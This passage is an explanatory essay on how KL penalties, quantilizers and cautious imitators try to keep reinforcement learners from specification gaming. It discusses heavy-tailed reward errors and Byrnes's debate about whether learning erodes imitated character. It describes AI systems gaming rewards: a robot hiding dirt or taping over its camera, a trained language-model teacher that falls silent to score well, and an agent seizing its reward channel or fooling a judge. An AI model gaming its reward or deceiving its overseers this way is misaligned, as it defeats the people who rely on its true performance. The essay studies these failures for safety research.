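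The amount of protection depends on β, the strength of the penalty. With the table-clearing demonstrator as the reference, use of the mat rises from 1% to about 8% at β = 0.1 and to over 99% at β = 0.02. At β = 0.1 the robot is arguably still an improvement on her, because it almost never stands idle, but at β = 0.02 it almost always uses the cheat the penalty was supposed to discourage.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes this kind of training as a Bayesian update, with the imitator as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Enough reward can therefore make the learner prefer any action that has a nonzero probability under the imitator. If that probability is p, the KL divergence of always taking the action is log(1/p), which is only 13.8 for an action the demonstrator takes one time in a million.

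### Choosing among the best of what a person might do

Jessica Taylor proposed another way to combine an imitator with a reward, the quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by MIRI, the AI safety institute where she worked, explains the rule. The agent ranks the imitator's possible actions by expected reward, keeps the top fraction q, weighted by how likely the imitator is to take each one, and picks from these at random.

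For the table-clearing robot, the mat ranks first with a reward of 0.9, then the bin with 0.7, then doing nothing with 0:

| q | Probability of the mat | Probability of the bin | Probability of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the demonstrator) | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 98.9% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 98% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Removing the worst actions and rescaling the rest can multiply the probability of an action by at most 1/q. If D(a) is the imitator's probability for action a and Q(a) is the quantilizer's, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Let h(a) be the harm that action a does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

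expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm of the imitator) / q

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 does at most ten times as much harm as the imitator on average, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. If hiding dirt is the only harm, every row of the table reaches the limit.

Taylor also proved that this is the best possible guarantee of its kind. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* explains that if you know only that the imitator does a limited amount of harm on average, you can't do better than quantilizing. The commenter adds that taking the best of n samples is simpler and almost as good. It has a similar limit, since each sample has probability D(a) of being action a, so the chance of choosing a is at most n · D(a).

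Unlike the effect of a KL penalty, this limit doesn't depend on how large the reward is. Over 30 days, taping a photograph of a clean table over the camera earned a reward of 29.8, against 21 for using the bin. Suppose the demonstrator would tape over the camera one time in a million and otherwise nearly always use the bin. With a KL penalty at β = 0.5, the robot is 44 times as likely to tape over the camera as to use the bin. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 tapes over it at most one time in 100,000.

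The guarantee weakens when the agent makes many choices. If a robot quantilizes each of 20 movements separately with q = 0.5, a particular sequence can become 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely as it was under the demonstrator. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and that their behavior depends heavily on the choice of imitator. Quantilizing whole plans would avoid this multiplication, but whole plans are harder to rank than single movements.

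In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Carey (2019) splits an agent's true performance into the stated reward and everything the reward leaves out. Quantilizing has the best guarantee when the part left out can be very bad but only moderately good, as when the agent could break a vase that the reward doesn't mention. If there is a limit on how bad that part can be but not on how good, either plain imitation or plain maximization has a better guarantee. If there is no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee.

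Carey also built quantilizers by cloning the best-scoring fraction of human recordings in three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward instead of for moving. In all three tasks, the quantilizers had better true performance than reinforcement learning on the flawed reward. Only the strictest quantilizer in the hopping task was clearly better than plain imitation, and in the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. A lack of data may partly explain the worse results, since the best 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is about four games.

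### When the imitator is only a guess about people

So far the reference has been the demonstrator herself, but a real developer has only a model trained to imitate her. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the penalty can fail because of this difference. Cohen and Hutter, who both worked on the paper, have also argued that pure imitation is probably safe.

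Suppose the demonstrator never smashes the vase, but her clone smashes it with probability 1%. A robot that smashes the vase 1% of the time can match the clone exactly and incur no penalty, although its divergence from the demonstrator is infinite. A robot that always smashes it is penalized for a divergence of 4.6 nats from the clone. Training the clone reduces KL(demonstrator ‖ clone), and the penalty limits KL(robot ‖ clone), but KL(robot ‖ demonstrator) can be infinite even if both are tiny.

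More training would shrink that 1%, but Cohen and colleagues show that even an ideal imitator must give some probability to behaviour no human would show. Their ideal imitator gives shorter programs more weight, like the predictor in Christiano's argument about simulated universes. When the power fails for the first time, one program predicts that the demonstrator will go on clearing the table as before. Another makes the same predictions up to the first power cut, but then predicts that she will do whatever earns the most reward. Both fit the recordings equally well, because the recordings contain no power cut. If the second program is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the first one's weight.

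Cohen and colleagues prove a formal version of this. When something happens for the first time, some policy can earn nearly the maximum reward from then on while keeping its total divergence from the imitator below a fixed limit. The limit is roughly the length of the extra code in the longer program. This code has to describe the event and the reward function, search for a high-scoring policy, and specify a number that combines the target score with the imitator's past predictions. The code doesn't get longer if the agent acts for years, and the theorem holds however careful the demonstrator was.

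The agent incurs this penalty only once, so the extra reward can eventually outweigh it. If the clone treated each day separately, a robot that always hid the dirt would add 4.6 to its divergence every day. At β = 0.1, that is a daily penalty of 0.46 for an extra reward of 0.2 over using the bin, so hiding the dirt wouldn't be worthwhile. But suppose the clone assigns a probability of 1 in 22,000 to the demonstrator hiding the dirt every day after the power cut. A robot that does this adds a total of 10 to its divergence, however long it continues. The penalty is 1.0, which the extra reward offsets in five days. Making the penalty ten times as strong delays this to day 50.

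More recordings help because they leave fewer simple events unseen, but the improvement is extremely slow. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They cite self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Replacing KL divergence with another measure of distance wouldn't necessarily help. Total variation distance measures how much probability has moved from some actions to others. An agent limited this way does best by moving probability to whichever action earns the most reward, even if the demonstrator would never take it. A KL limit would at least rule out such actions if the reference were a perfect copy of the demonstrator.

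These results describe an ideal imitator that nobody can run. They also matter only if getting near-maximal reward is dangerous, as it would be if the agent could take over its own reward channel and was clever enough to see how.

### The teacher who said nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral. The model played a student in a written conversation, and a copy trained with reinforcement learning played the teacher. The teacher's reward was a score from 0 to 1 for how positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers capped the teacher's total divergence from the original model at either 10 or 20 per conversation, and built the network so that it couldn't exceed the cap.

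The teacher learned to say nothing. If the student also said nothing, the scoring program gave the empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. With a budget of 20, the teacher used much of it at the start to establish the silence, after which the original model predicted that the silence would continue. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. A budget of 10 was too small for all of this, but the teacher was still silent much of the time. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, rated the original model's teaching better than the 10-budget teacher's in about 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-budget teacher's in about 89%.

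With a budget of 10, the trained model can always do something that the original model would do one time in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so they conclude that the trained teacher is further from real people than from the model of them. This is plausible, but nobody counted such conversations, and web text contains many broken transcripts.

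The agent was silent at least as often in longer conversations, even though the same divergence budget had to cover more text. We would expect this if the agent draws on the budget only once, when it switches behaviour. This suggests that developers who monitor the average divergence per token could miss a large change in behaviour.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. The agent exploited silence, a simple behaviour that the imitator didn't rule out. But the theorem's dangerous policies are simple because they maximize reward, while silence is simple for a different reason, and a silent teacher isn't a catastrophe.

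### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose tying the agent to a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help the rest of the time. With three explanations of the table-clearing demonstrator, it might look like this:

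| | Bin | Mat | Nothing | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1 | 88% | 2% | 10% | – |
| Explanation 2 | 90% | 1% | 9% | – |
| Explanation 3 | 95% | 0% | 5% | – |
| Cautious imitator | 88% | 0% | 5% | 7% |

If the set of explanations includes the true one, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. An agent that stays within a given divergence of this imitator therefore stays at least as close to the demonstrator. The developer can make the set very likely to include the true explanation by discarding explanations only when they become very improbable. After a first power cut, the explanations would disagree, so the agent would ask its owner what to do instead of exploiting the disagreement.

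Nobody knows how to build this for a large network. An obvious approximation is to train several networks and compare their predictions, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on it where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the networks might all miss the same possibility. Somebody also has to answer the questions. The chance of asking falls over time, and the sum of its cubes is finite, but the chance could still be 1/√t at step t. That would mean about 200 questions in the first 10,000 steps, with no limit on the total.

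### Rare, enormous errors in the reward

The penalty can also fail when the reference is perfect, if the reward has the wrong kind of errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the reward as true value plus error. They call the error heavy-tailed if the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. In that case, some policies earn as much reward as you like, with a divergence as close to zero as you like, and are no better than the reference in true value. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.)

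These policies behave normally nearly all the time and very occasionally produce something with an enormous score. Suppose a policy raises its average score by at least 10 in this way. The table gives its divergence from a reference whose chance of scoring above t is either 1/t² (heavy-tailed) or e^(−t) (light-tailed):

| Score t that the policy exceeds | How often it does so | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
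|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 10.0 |

When the error in the reward has a heavy tail, the learner incurs an ever smaller penalty for exploiting rarer and larger errors, whereas with a light tail the penalty stays the same. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value is unbounded, then weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit.

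Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for high-scoring text found strings so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would create a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. But the errors of real reward models probably aren't independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think this dependence is why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall even though such rewards seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty can't be the only reason RLHF has worked as well as it has.

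A developer can rule out heavy tails by limiting the reward, and most programs that check a model's answer already do this by giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. But limits can introduce errors. If a trading program's reward stops falling once its losses reach some maximum, the program has no incentive to avoid losing a hundred times more.

The penalty can protect only models that are trained with it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* notes that many algorithms in use only approximate the penalized objective. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all the leading language models were tied to a predictive model in this way, but that may not be true of every model trained to reason. Shenfeld and colleagues, for example, trained models on mathematics without the penalty, and the models stayed fairly close to the original only because nearby policies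 could earn the full reward.

### Does discovery wear the imitation away?

An agent that has to stay close to what people do may also be unable to discover much that people haven't. Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), argues that this makes the combination of a reinforcement learner and an imitator unstable. Byrnes, a safety researcher who mainly studies brain-like AI, thinks there are only two workable explanations for how an AI could find actions that succeed in building a company or inventing a science. It may be imitating skilled people, or it may be searching for actions that bring about certain outcomes, which he calls consequentialism.

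Byrnes says that imitators of people aren't ruthless by default, because most people aren't, but that search algorithms are, because they exploit whatever objective they are given. For example, an objective that penalizes lying turns into one that penalizes getting caught. He thinks language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation in pretraining, and so will never go far beyond human knowledge unless somebody changes how they learn. In his view, developers will either make that change, which would bring in consequentialism, or, as he expects, reach superintelligence through another kind of AI that already relies on it.

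Byrnes defends the claim that imitation isn't enough by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years, where they develop new sciences, as humanity did without outside help. The models would need to keep updating their weights, because whole new fields wouldn't fit in a prompt or be usable there. They would also need a way to choose which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would accumulate. He therefore argues that the selection has to depend on results, and that over the centuries it would remove almost all of pretraining's influence.

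A KL penalty wouldn't necessarily stop this. A fixed reference would keep the models close to their state when the box closed, but if developers replaced the reference with the latest model after each round, the changes would add up. For the table-clearing robot at β = 0.1, use of the mat would rise from 1% to 8%, 38%, 82% and then 97% over four rounds, even though no single round moved it very far.

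Byrnes had made a similar point to Cole Wyeth, who wanted to base a safety plan on pure imitation. If an agent learns Pac-Man from people who are kind to the ghosts and then trains with the score as its reward, it will soon stop being kind. Byrnes thinks that skipping the extra training sacrifices far too much capability, because a pure imitator can't go on learning for years as a person can.

Wyeth replied that a better imitator could also imitate how people learn. Byrnes doubts this. He argues that a language model trained on the diaries of a thousand people who spent a month studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, would learn category theory and the usual beginners' mistakes, but not how to work out a subject that doesn't exist yet. In *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he adds that if developers built a system that kept retraining itself, its ability to keep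 learning would come from the retraining program, not from imitation.

They discussed a test that someone could run. A network would learn from records of AlphaZero improving from a beginner to a grandmaster, then have to continue improving to a far superhuman level with its weights fixed. Wyeth agreed that this would fail with present methods but expected future imitators to succeed if they could play about as many practice games as AlphaZero did. Such a system might no longer be a pure imitator, since the results of those games would help determine what it learned.

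### Could a trained character last?

A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that people are consequentialists too: they pursue goals and invent things, but their social instincts usually keep them from being ruthless. A model that imitates people might pick up something like those instincts and keep them while it learns from results. The commenter also noted that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language-model training, which should make Byrnes less sure that language models' abilities come from pretraining. R1-Zero's large gain in mathematics supports this second objection, though pretraining may have supplied much of what reinforcement learning brought out.

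Even so, this commenter thought developers would probably make such a system ruthless by accident. Another was more hopeful and suggested continuing to train the model's character as it learns. In character training, a model writes responses that follow a description of good values and then learns from them. If every century in the box adds as much training material as the models started with, the original human text is only 1% of the total after 99 centuries. But if developers devote a tenth of each new batch to character, that share doesn't shrink, however long the box stays closed.

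Byrnes answered that character training works because, in human writing, a promise to be honest usually comes before something honest. The further a model drifts from that writing, the less reason there is to expect its promises to have the same effect. Developers could instead use a fixed judge, but strong training would teach the model to fool the judge, and weak training wouldn't correct a model that had already drifted too far.

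The hopeful commenter pointed out that people also interpret new experiences through their existing values, which often strengthens those values. If a model did the same, learning from results wouldn't necessarily erode its character. This is a fair reply to the claim that dilution is inevitable, but it assumes that the model's values are still good enough to guide each update. The commenter thought a good character had an over 50% chance of surviving in human-level systems, but was more nervous about superintelligence.
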